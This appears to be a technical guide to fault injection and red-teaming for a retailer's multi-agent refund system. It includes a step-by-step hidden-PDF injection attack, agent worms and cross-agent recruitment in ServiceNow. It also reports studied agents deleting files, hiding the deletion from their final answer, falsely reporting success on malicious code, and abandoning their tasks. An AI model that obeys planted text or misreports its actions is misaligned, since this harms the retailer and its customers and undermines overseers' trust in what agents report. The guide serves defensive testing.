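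All three measures should use the number of injected faults as the denominator. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calculates the repair rate only among tasks in which the system reacted to a fault. By that measure, a system that reacts to 10 of 100 faults and repairs nine scores 90%, even though it missed the other 90. The paper also reports the share of previously solved tasks that the system still solves under a fault, which doesn't have this problem.

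A system can prevent duplicate payments and still fail to recover. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested the software that carries out an agent's actions. Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect, as when the payment service rejects a second payment for the same case. In 200 trials with crashes and repeated requests, the version with every safeguard never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each did so 117 times.

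Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the restarted software checks the outside system to see what happened. The software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after an action, it could no longer determine whether the action had happened. In the refund system, the customer would have the money while the case remained open, and an employee might then issue a second refund by hand. A test that only counts payments in the ledger would not detect this, so testers should also check the case status.

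The full set of safeguards cut throughput to about one-seventh of the simplest version's, which hardly matters at 14 refunds an hour. It also had a weakness. The software wouldn't close an action without saved evidence, so when Xu made evidence saving fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. Xu's preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and the target was a small test database. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but the retailer shouldn't expect the same rates.

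### Combining faults

The 15 faults in the table form 105 pairs, most of which aren't worth testing. The informative pairs combine a fault with the loss of its safeguard. If the payment agent normally checks the ledger after a lost reply, testers should suppress the reply and take the ledger offline at the same time. The agent should then leave the case unresolved and call for help, because it could be wrong whether it guesses that the payment went through or that it failed.

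Zhou and colleagues corrupted a handoff in a chain of agents, and the chain failed in all 18 runs. When they added protections that rejected the bad evidence and fetched a fresh copy, all 18 runs succeeded. When the same fault also affected the fresh copy, all 18 failed again.

Heavy load is another useful second fault. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a small orchestration flaw that makes agents repeatedly plan and hand off the same work until resources run short. Parts of the system then fail, agents invent the missing results, and later agents accept them. To approximate this, the retailer could slow the policy lookup while 200 requests wait in the queue, then search the approvals for policy clauses that don't exist.

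### When the orchestrator stops and other agents continue

A sub-agent works on a task assigned by another agent. It becomes orphaned if it keeps working after that agent has stopped. The refund design forbids temporary agents, but its permanent agents can be orphaned too.

Suppose the orchestrator crashes just after sending a case number to the payment agent. The customer then writes to withdraw her claim because her kettle works after all. Nobody passes the message on, so the payment agent sends the money. When the orchestrator restarts, it finds the case marked "in progress" and assigns it again. An employee who notices wrong refunds might also shut down the orchestrator deliberately and wrongly believe that the whole system has stopped.

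Teams more often test the opposite failure, in which the orchestrator keeps running and a worker dies. For example, Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, the manual for an open-source orchestrator's fault-injection toolkit, lists an agent that dies mid-task, an overloaded provider, a missing file and a full disk. To test for orphans, the retailer can kill the orchestrator while ten cases are at different stages, watch the ledger for an hour, and restart it. The system passes if no payment begins after a fixed time limit and exactly one agent is responsible for each case after the restart.

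The system can meet this criterion with a lease, a permission that expires unless the orchestrator renews it. With a 60-second lease, the payment service starts refusing new payments a minute after the last renewal. An instruction such as "stop if the orchestrator fails" is weaker, because the payment agent can't distinguish a crashed orchestrator from one that has nothing to send.

Leases introduce a new fault to test, in which two orchestrators run at once. If testers freeze the orchestrator for 90 seconds instead of killing it, the system may start a replacement before the original resumes, and both will then assign the same cases. The payment service should accept requests only from the current lease holder and pay each approval only once.

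### Chains, hierarchies and groups of peers

The arrangement of the agents affects how far an error spreads. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems, two for each of three arrangements. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, maths, translation and text evaluation.

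Chains, in which each agent passes work to the next, lost 23.7 points out of 100 on average. Groups of peers that talk to one another lost 10.5, and hierarchies lost 5.5. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, without explaining the difference. The researchers attribute the hierarchies' smaller losses to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. An orchestrator with one reader and one checker doesn't get several answers, so it lacks this advantage.

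Experiments with newer models confirm the weakness of chains but not the advantage of hierarchies.

| Arrangement | Points lost, Huang, Zhou and colleagues | Points lost on programming tasks, AgentChaos | Tasks completed despite a fault, Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 23.7 | 46.5 to 49.3 | 3.3% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5 | 17.7 to 24.2 (a judge above debating agents) | 3.2% (a supervisor with one worker) |
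| Peers | 10.5 | 15.4 to 21.4 | – |
| Chain with a second path for evidence | – | – | 53.0% |

The AgentChaos figures cover four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. AgentChaos claims that the systems rank in the same order with all four, but in its own table only the chain's position as the most fragile is consistent, and the order of the other systems varies.

Zhou and colleagues kept the tasks and models the same across arrangements, which makes their comparison cleaner. Their supervisor had only one worker and did no better than a chain. The best design, which they call "flat", was a chain with an extra route that carried the worker's evidence directly to the final decision. When the last handoff went missing, this route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. It made almost no difference when faults occurred before the evidence existed.

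The gap between 53% and 3% partly reflects the choice of faults, because five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment hit the last handoff, where only the flat design had an alternative route. The scoring was also strict, and some runs with the right answer failed for lack of evidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second route to the facts helps, but only weak evidence for any particular arrangement of agents.

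The refund system has an orchestrator, but each request still moves through the system in sequence, starting with a single reader. The checker has a second source of information because it looks up the order itself. This helps if the reader misstates the price, but not if the reader picks the customer's other order, because the checker then loads the wrong record. Ordinary code could search the original email for an order number and compare it with the one on the form. This would add another source without showing the checker more untrusted text.

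Switching to a better model is a less reliable remedy than changing the system's design. In a matched comparison by Zhou and colleagues, changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat design rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. Jia and colleagues found a case in which the stronger model did much worse. They told a reviewing agent to trust another agent's answers without checking them, then inserted errors into those answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.6% of the tasks it had solved before. With GPT-5, it solved 6.3%, because the reviewer followed the bad instruction more closely. The retailer should therefore repeat its failure injections when it upgrades a model, even if the new model scores higher on benchmarks.

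The type of repair also has to match the fault, because resending a message doesn't correct wrong information in it. In a set of 106 failures, Zhou and colleagues found that resending messages and suppressing duplicates rescued 67.9%, and checking the evidence rescued the other 32.1%. No failure was rescued by both types of repair.

### From injected errors to wrong refunds

Suppose testers insert 100 errors into the reader's forms. The payment agent's check stops 62 of them because it finds no valid approval. The checker has referred some of the others to staff, and a human stops 23. The remaining 15 become wrong refunds, so the system contains 85% of the errors. If the reader makes a mistake on 2% of real emails, the retailer can expect:

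10,000 requests × 2% × 15% = 30 wrong refunds a month

This uses up almost a third of the 100 wrong refunds that the retailer accepts, before counting mistakes by the checker or faults in the payment service. With a sample of 100, the true share of such errors that get through could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, which would mean 44 wrong refunds a month.

The result depends heavily on the human reviewer. If the reviewer approved everything, 38 of the 100 errors would get through, or 76 a month. If the reviewer is absent, the 23 cases should wait. The test may also overstate the reviewer's accuracy, because people find more errors when they know the queue is full of them. Testers can mix each injected error with nine correct cases and not tell the reviewer which is which.

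The prediction assumes that injected errors resemble natural ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 injected errors named an item that wasn't on the order, and 4 of those got through. The other 20 named a different order from the same customer, and 11 of those got through. If real mistakes are mostly of the second kind, the test's average of 15% greatly underestimates how many will get through.

| Reader error | Became wrong refunds in the test | Share of injected errors | Share of natural errors |
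| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item not on the order | 4 of 80 (5%) | 80% | 30% |
| Customer's other order | 11 of 20 (55%) | 20% | 70% |
| All errors | – | 15% get through | 40% get through |

With the natural mix, the system would issue 80 wrong refunds a month instead of 30. The 299 requests replayed in staging are too few to show which figure is right, because they would contain about one wrong refund if the monthly figure is 30 and about two if it is 80.

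Injected errors can also be too easy to catch, even when their types are right. Natural errors tend to occur on emails that confuse the reader, and these may confuse the checker too. If testers insert an error into a form made from a clear email, the quoted complaint will contradict the form, which helps the checker notice the error. Huang, Zhou and colleagues also saw an obvious inserted error prompt other agents to ask for corrections, after which the faulty agent repaired older mistakes as well. Some systems scored higher with the errors than without them. Tests can also be biased in the other direction if testers corrupt forms more severely than the reader ever would.

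The best source of realistic errors is the reader agent's own record. If its individual validation covered 1,000 emails, a 2% error rate would have produced about 20 real mistakes. Testers can put each mistake back into the case where it happened and see what the other agents do. With only 20 errors, the result is a rough estimate. For tools, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases the frequency of each fault on incidents in 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These frequencies are a reasonable starting point for a retailer with no incident history of its own.

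### What counts as a pass

Controls in ordinary code should contain every injected fault. If one duplicated message produces two payments, the system fails the test, however many other duplicates it caught. For faults that a model's judgement must catch, the retailer can multiply how often each fault occurs in normal operation by the share that gets through, then add up the results. The total must be far enough below the limit of 100 wrong refunds to leave room for faults that aren't on the list.

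Deployment should also stay blocked if any high-severity fault never reached its target, if a case has no responsible agent after a restart, or if staff have to rely on memory to determine whether a customer received money.

Weak injection exercises usually just switch off whole services. Those tests are easy to run and produce visible errors, and most systems pass them. A reviewer should look for tests that inject truncated messages and wrong values in the right format, and for at least one test in which the approver agrees to everything. The reviewer should also ask which injections led to repairs. If none did, the team may have chosen only faults it already knew the system could handle.

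## How prompt injection, agent hijacking and goal manipulation work between agents

Fault injection imitates accidents, but a customer can also make the refund system fail deliberately, using only text. This works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material it is supposed to process.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer's name, well-written code sends the database the command and the name separately, so the database doesn't run any command contained in the name. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the task, the customer's email and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security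 Centre (NCSC), describes common defences as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

Developers divide a model's input with role labels, such as "system" for their own instructions, "user" for whoever sets the task and "tool" for anything a tool returns. They train models to obey the system and user text and to treat tool output only as information. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no dedicated mechanism for this separation in any of nine models. Better prompts and further training did not produce a model that reliably separated instructions from data and remained useful.

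Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside newer models. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the text never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then labelled real user messages as tool output, the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76–88%. The models apparently inferred the speaker from the text's style.

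In another experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send out a secret file. Ye and colleagues framed the same command in 212 ways, some of which simply claimed that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

The classifiers ran on only four models of moderate size, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones. In a separate test by the same researchers, a standard injection worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Adding forged reasoning in the style of the model's own raised the success rate to 56–70%. The researchers conclude that models mostly recognise attacks that resemble their training examples, which would explain why unfamiliar ones succeed.

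In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model as its user, for instance in a chat window. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where an agent will read it, such as an email, an attachment or a web page. The refund system has no chat window and handles emails as data, so it is mainly exposed to indirect injection.

The location of the text also matters. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the same unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a project's documentation as when it appeared in a code or data file. Agents have to follow documentation to do their work, and *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) points out that restricting their trust in it would impair them. The retailer's returns policy is this kind of document, so a sentence that an attacker slipped into it would probably influence the checker more than the same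 sentence in an email.

### A way in, a result and a changed aim

Prompt injection is a route into the system and hijacking is a possible result, although people often use these terms and "goal manipulation" interchangeably. An injection may not lead to hijacking, because the agent that reads the planted text may ignore it or code may reject what that agent then writes. Hijacking can also happen without an injection, for example if a dishonest employee rewrites the payment agent's instructions.

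Goal manipulation changes an agent's goal while the agent still appears to do its job. A checker whose goal had become pleasing customers would still open the order, read the policy and cite a clause. Injected text, a false memory or a badly chosen performance target could cause this change. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 monthly claims are borderline and the checker should refuse 300 of them. If the new goal makes it approve 40% of those 300, the retailer pays 120 wrong refunds a month. This exceeds the retailer's limit, although each refund has a plausible justification.

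Testers therefore need different evidence for injection, hijacking and goal manipulation. They can find injected text in the logs and a hijacked payment in the ledger. To detect a changed goal, they have to compare many similar decisions, because no single one looks wrong. For example, they could run the same 200 borderline claims before and after the agents process a batch of manipulative emails, without resetting the agents' memory in between.

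### One attack, from attachment to payment

Suppose a customer's $180 coffee machine was delivered 70 days ago and works perfectly. After 30 days, the policy allows refunds only for damaged goods, and only once the returns desk has confirmed the damage. The customer emails a short complaint and attaches a PDF of the receipt. The PDF also contains white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice but software extracts along with everything else.

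| Step | What happens | Assumption that fails | Control that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The reader opens the PDF, where the hidden text tells it to report that the returns desk has confirmed the damage | An attachment contains only evidence | Staff handle attachments, and the reader receives only the body of the email |
| 2 | The reader includes this claim in the quoted complaint on its form | A correctly completed form is trustworthy | Code rejects any quotation that does not appear in the body of the email |
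| 3 | The orchestrator summarises the form in the case record as "damage confirmed by returns desk" | A statement from another agent is an established fact | Summaries keep the source of each claim, and only the returns desk's software can record an inspection |
| 4 | The checker reads the case record and approves $180 | The case record contains only what the retailer knows | After day 30, the approval store accepts an approval only if code finds the inspection in the returns desk's system |
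| 5 | The payment agent receives the case number, and the payment service finds a matching approval and pays | A valid approval is a justified one | A person confirms every refund after day 30 |

The attacker's instruction takes effect in the first two steps. After that, the other agents receive a false statement, so a filter that searches their messages for commands would find nothing. Integration testing showed that a similar false entry can also arise by accident, when agents repeatedly summarise a customer's remark.

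Some of the design's controls still work. The refund can go only to the card that paid for the order, and it can't exceed the price. The attacker gets back $180 of their own money and keeps the machine, but can't empty the account. No control in the original design checks whether the machine reached the returns desk.

Looking up the inspection is the most useful fix because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It stops the payment whether the false claim came from hidden text, an openly dishonest email or the reader's own mistake. Keeping attachments away from the reader blocks only one route of attack, since the attacker could put the same claim in the email itself.

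### How a request gains authority

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, demonstrated a similar chain in three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A user asked the system to look at a web page, which led the agents to download a malicious file. The file's contents imitated an error message saying that the file had to be run before it could be read. The agent that opened the file reported the "error" to the orchestrator, which tried to get around it by telling another agent to run the file.

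The researchers ran every combination of framework, model and wording ten times. On average, the malicious code ran in 45–64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator, compared with 0–1% for the older injection templates they tried. They describe the intermediate agents as confused deputies that repackage the attacker's request as a report from a trusted colleague. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run.

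These rates were measured on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now outdated, and shouldn't be applied to current models. But *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) includes a log of a comparable failure with a newer orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. One agent fetched a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file, and deleted the file. A second agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, confirmed that the summary was accurate and ran the same deletion. The orchestrator kept both agents in charge, and its final answer didn't mention the deletion. This was a single run, but it illustrates a problem with using one agent to check another, because the checking agent had to read the same poisoned page.

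In a larger comparison, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make 18 models install malware (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, 2025). Seventeen did so when the command came in the user's prompt, 15 when it was in a poisoned document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three that resisted the document but installed the malware when another agent passed on the command.

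The study probably overstates this difference. It counted a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in even one of as many as 18 runs, so a model on which the attack worked 10% of the time would have had an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 runs. The agent that received the command also had no task except to carry out the other agent's requests. A more serious problem for pre-deployment gates is that users still got correct answers in every successful attack through a document or another agent. A retailer that judged its system only by the replies to customers would miss such an attack.

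### Instructions that spread

A compromised agent can relay an attacker's instructions in its ordinary messages, so the attacker doesn't need access to the channels between agents (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026). To spread further, the instructions must also get each agent to copy them.

Morris II, an early demonstration, was a text-based worm that spread through email assistants that stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Over 20 successive transfers, the worm copied itself and carried out its task almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiment took place in a controlled setting,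 and nobody had observed such a worm on public email systems.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on unmodified OpenClaw, an open-source platform for long-running agents, on an isolated network. In 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, and the attack could spread through up to five successive agents. It mostly stopped spreading because models paraphrased the instructions until they no longer worked. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the critical controls turned on.

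Goals can spread too, through persuasion instead of exact copying. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project. One had instructions to promote a cause and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file. In one trial, agents promoting whale welfare abandoned their assignments and started a project to translate whale sounds.

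Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model were susceptible to a harmful cause, AI dominance over people, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt it. A brief warning in their instructions made agents nearly immune to such causes. Agents without a task of their own were easier to convert. When the cause's promoter could reach only one agent directly, the cause rarely spread to the others.

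These results are fairly reassuring for refund agents, which have narrow tasks and few connections. The researchers also gave the first agent its cause directly, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could start the process. However, harmless causes spread more readily than harmful ones, and an attacker is unlikely to tell a refund agent to seize power. A claim like "This retailer is generous to loyal customers" sounds harmless but could cost the retailer much more than an instruction to seize power. Testers should therefore use goals that sound like reasonable business advice.

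### Memory and tool descriptions

If an agent saves an attacker's text, the attack can take effect long after the original message. AgentWorm persuaded agents to write instructions into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at every start, so each agent later received those instructions as part of its own setup. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that training models to rank instructions by source doesn't directly address instructions that return later in this way, and that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems.

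In the refund system, a customer might write in March that the retailer has granted them an extended return period. The orchestrator saves this as a customer preference and does nothing else. In June the customer claims a refund on a 70-day-old order, and the checker finds the "preference" in the retailer's own records. A test of the March email alone would pass, so testers need to check the second visit too. To prevent the June payment, the retailer can store the source and an expiry date with each memory and let only staff record special terms.

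Tool descriptions create another route. The model reads each description as guidance on what the tool does and when to use it, so an outside supplier who writes one is writing part of the agent's instructions. Suppose the retailer connects the checker to a courier's tracking tool, and an update to the description adds an instruction to include the customer's full order history with every query. The checker might comply even though no customer sent an attack and the tracking results remain correct.

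*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that poisoned tool descriptions redirected agents in 42% of attempts. In the AgentWorm trials, malicious add-on packages succeeded 82% of the time, well above the average for all routes. The retailer can keep an approved copy of each tool description and prevent the system from starting if the current one differs. Code between the agent and the tool can also limit what leaves the system, in this case to the tracking number.

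### Recruiting other agents in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software for handling IT requests and other internal business. Its Now Assist agents can discover one another and pass work between themselves. The security company AppOmni found that it could use a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones. Together, the agents read and changed records and emailed the contents of some to outside addresses, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

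This is a second-order injection because the text reaches one agent but exploits another's permissions. According to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Aaron Costello of AppOmni called the result "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. Accepting those defaults connected a customer's agents without anyone deciding that they should be able to call each other.

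The case is a researcher's demonstration, and the AI Agent Index, a public database of agent products, lists it as risk research rather than an incident. The Index found no published third-party tests of the product. AppOmni's article recommends a monitoring tool that the company sells. It also recommends supervising execution, stopping agents from overriding that supervision and isolating their duties, none of which requires buying the tool. In the refund system, the map of permitted handoffs already forbids such recruitment. Testers should confirm this by trying to make the reader agent contact the payment agent, since a vendor's default setting may have opened a connection that the map omits.

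### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | How it works | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter | A program or second model searches text for instructions and blocks or removes them | New wording, false claims that contain no instruction, and honest messages blocked by mistake |
| Model training | The model learns to give instructions in tool output less weight | Unfamiliar attacks, and planted text that returns as the agent's own memory |
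| Separate reader and actor | The agent that reads untrusted text has no powerful tools and passes on only fixed fields | False values in those fields, and anything that fits into a free-text field |
| Limits on combinations | No agent may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and outside action | Harm that needs only two of them, and agents that together combine all three |

Paul and Nandy measured several defences on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 texts each on three models and reported the highest success rate for each route. A filter at every agent's boundary cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. At that rate, the retailer would hold up about 230 harmless emails a month if it screened each one once.

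Signing the messages between agents and recording their origin reduced attacks on that channel from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, so an outsider can't impersonate the orchestrator. But the reader agent in the coffee machine attack would have put a valid signature on a false form. Access limits stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but they can't block the refund function for the payment agent, which needs it.

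Together, the defences reduced average attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also used fixed attack texts and models from 2024. Attackers can do much better by revising their texts after each failure. In *IterInject* (2026), this raised success from almost zero to between 33% and 90% on four models.

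Separating the reader from the agents that act gives stronger protection if the fields passed between them are narrow. If the reader must choose one of eight reasons for a return, a hijacked reader can at worst choose the wrong one. Code can also verify the order number, but a quoted complaint of 500 characters can carry almost any claim or instruction. Removing the complaint would prevent this, but the checker could no longer judge whether a description amounts to "damaged on arrival", so staff would have to handle those claims.

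The last defence is to keep any one agent from meeting all three conditions that a theft usually needs. An attacker must be able to get text to the agent, and the agent must have something worth stealing and be able to act outside the system. Under Meta's version, the "Agents Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should meet at most two of these conditions. The reader agent satisfies the rule because it sees untrusted text but can't open order records or pay. The payment agent handles sensitive payments but receives only a case number, not the customer's words.

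The checker breaks the rule because it reads the complaint, opens order records and writes approvals that release payments. The retailer could stop the checker from reading the complaint, or require a person to confirm any approval that depends on it. Reviewers also have to apply the rule to the whole path from the email to the refund, as well as to each agent, because the false claim about the coffee machine passed through several agents before it led to a payment.

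### Whether the model itself can solve the problem

Some researchers want to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model represents its input. Models turn each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to those numbers when the token belongs to data. The word "pay" then has a different representation in an email than in an instruction. The modified models separated instructions from data much better without losing performance, and they resisted more attacks in benchmarks even without dedicated safety training.

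Ye and colleagues also think a robust defence needs boundaries that persist inside the model. They think training on more examples of attacks doesn't fix the cause and makes models more likely to treat legitimate requests as suspect. For example, an agent that learned to treat every request to upload a file as an attack would also refuse such requests from its own user.

NCSC is more pessimistic and thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way database injection can be, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. It therefore advises treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing the system to limit the damage. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Dehghantanha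 similarly tells operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the question as open research. It finds that labels, delimiters and written warnings don't create a hard security boundary, but it lists possible remedies both inside and outside the model. The external remedies include policy engines, which are programs that decide which content may authorise an action. ASIDE's results support further work on models, but they don't refute NCSC's position, because some attacks still succeed even when benchmark scores improve, and a determined attacker will look for those.

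For refunds, the case for containment is stronger, because even perfectly separating instructions from data would not be enough. The reader would then ignore the hidden command in the PDF, but the customer could write openly that the returns desk had confirmed the damage. A model could correctly treat that claim as data and still accept it as true. Only a lookup in the returns desk's system would show that it was false.

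Better models would still help, because fewer attacks would reach the controls and fewer honest claims would need human review. But the retailer should set the payment agent's permissions as if an injection will succeed. The daily cap in the payment service limits losses to $20,000 a day. If the retailer can't afford to lose that much, it should lower the cap, even if the model resists attacks well in tests.

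## Running the red-team exercise and judging the result

The approval check and the daily cap limit losses only if they withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. At the red-team gate, testers attack the assembled refund system in staging to find out whether both controls hold. Unlike chatbot testers, who look mainly for harmful text, agent testers look for harmful actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that an agent can answer politely while leaking data through a tool, and so pass a test that examines only its replies.

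### Setting the rules of the attack

Testers first need a list of forbidden actions that ordinary code can recognise in the ledger, the outgoing mail and the logs. For the refund system, it could contain these:

- a payment to an account that is not on file for the order
- a payment without a matching approval, or for more than the approved amount
- a second refund for the same item
- a message that reveals another customer's data
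- a change by an agent to the returns policy, a permission or a log

A customer's convincing lie about a broken kettle is not on the list, because the retailer has accepted it as residual risk. Any wrong refund such a lie causes counts towards the 1% limit.

Next, the team decides what the attacker can reach. Dehghantanha distinguishes outside users, people who control content that an agent reads, component suppliers, insiders, and compromised outside services. For refunds, most of these people already appear in the design review's backward traces, and testers can add the tracking tool's developer and the payment company. Each role needs limits. For example, a tester who plays a customer may send emails and attachments from three accounts but may not edit the policy page. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that teams with high-risk systems write down these limits, the social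 engineering they allow, and the criteria for success.

How much the testers should know about the defences is less obvious. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should give human testers the details of every defence. Real attackers usually know less, so such a test can overstate the danger. For a release gate, overstating the danger is better than understating it, because the exercise lasts a week or two and a fraudster has months to learn the same details by trial and error.

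The budget should cover attempts, accounts and working time. Meeting the criterion for an attacker with 50 tries requires about 2,920 test attempts without a success. If each run costs 10 cents, those attempts cost $292, while two testers at $1,000 a day each cost $10,000 for a five-day week.

Testers should also be free to revise an attack after each failure. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model the results of its earlier attempts, and it succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts. Sending 2,920 prepared emails is therefore a much weaker test than 2,920 attempts by someone who learns from each one. The calculation behind that number also assumes independent attempts, so with an adaptive attacker the retailer should treat it as a minimum number of attempts, not as proof of 95% confidence.

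### How the test method changes the answer

AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, was an early standard for testing agent hijacking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from its work in a simulated office, travel service, Slack workspace or bank. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used it to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025).

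Red-teamers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks tailored to this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know a system in detail.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% success rate per attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so attacks on some tasks must have failed nearly every time. The average therefore doesn't show which harms an attacker can cause easily.

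Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long outdated, but Nasr and colleagues found the same effect in 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attackers revised each attempt in response to the defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or human ingenuity. These adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For example, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. It had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

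These are worst-case figures. The researchers had plenty of computing power, chose the attack most likely to work against each defence, and in some tests could see the score a filter gave their text for how suspicious it looked, which a customer wouldn't see. Still, a retailer can't rely on a vendor's near-zero result unless the attackers in the vendor's test knew about the defence and could adapt to it.

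Public competitions let many people attack the same systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one with nearly 2,000 participants, $171,800 in prizes and 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants caused every type of forbidden behaviour in every model. Attacks through planted data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The refund system is exposed to attacks through planted data because any email it reads could contain them.

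In a follow-up, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people attacked 13 newer models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate depends on which attacks are counted. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the attacks that participants thought good enough to submit for judging.

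Claude Opus 4.5 also did much worse when attackers could try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

### Results from 2026

Newer models resist these attacks better, but they differ widely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5. TechFeed reports that the benchmark used contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced the one built from the 2025 competition because Claude models had come to resist nearly all of its attacks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model they trained to attack other models. *INFUSE* (2026)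 is a fixed benchmark from October.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's report, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's report, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic's report, within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's report, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, average over attempts | Below 4% |
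| GPT-5.4 | *INFUSE*, by a model judge | 12.6% |

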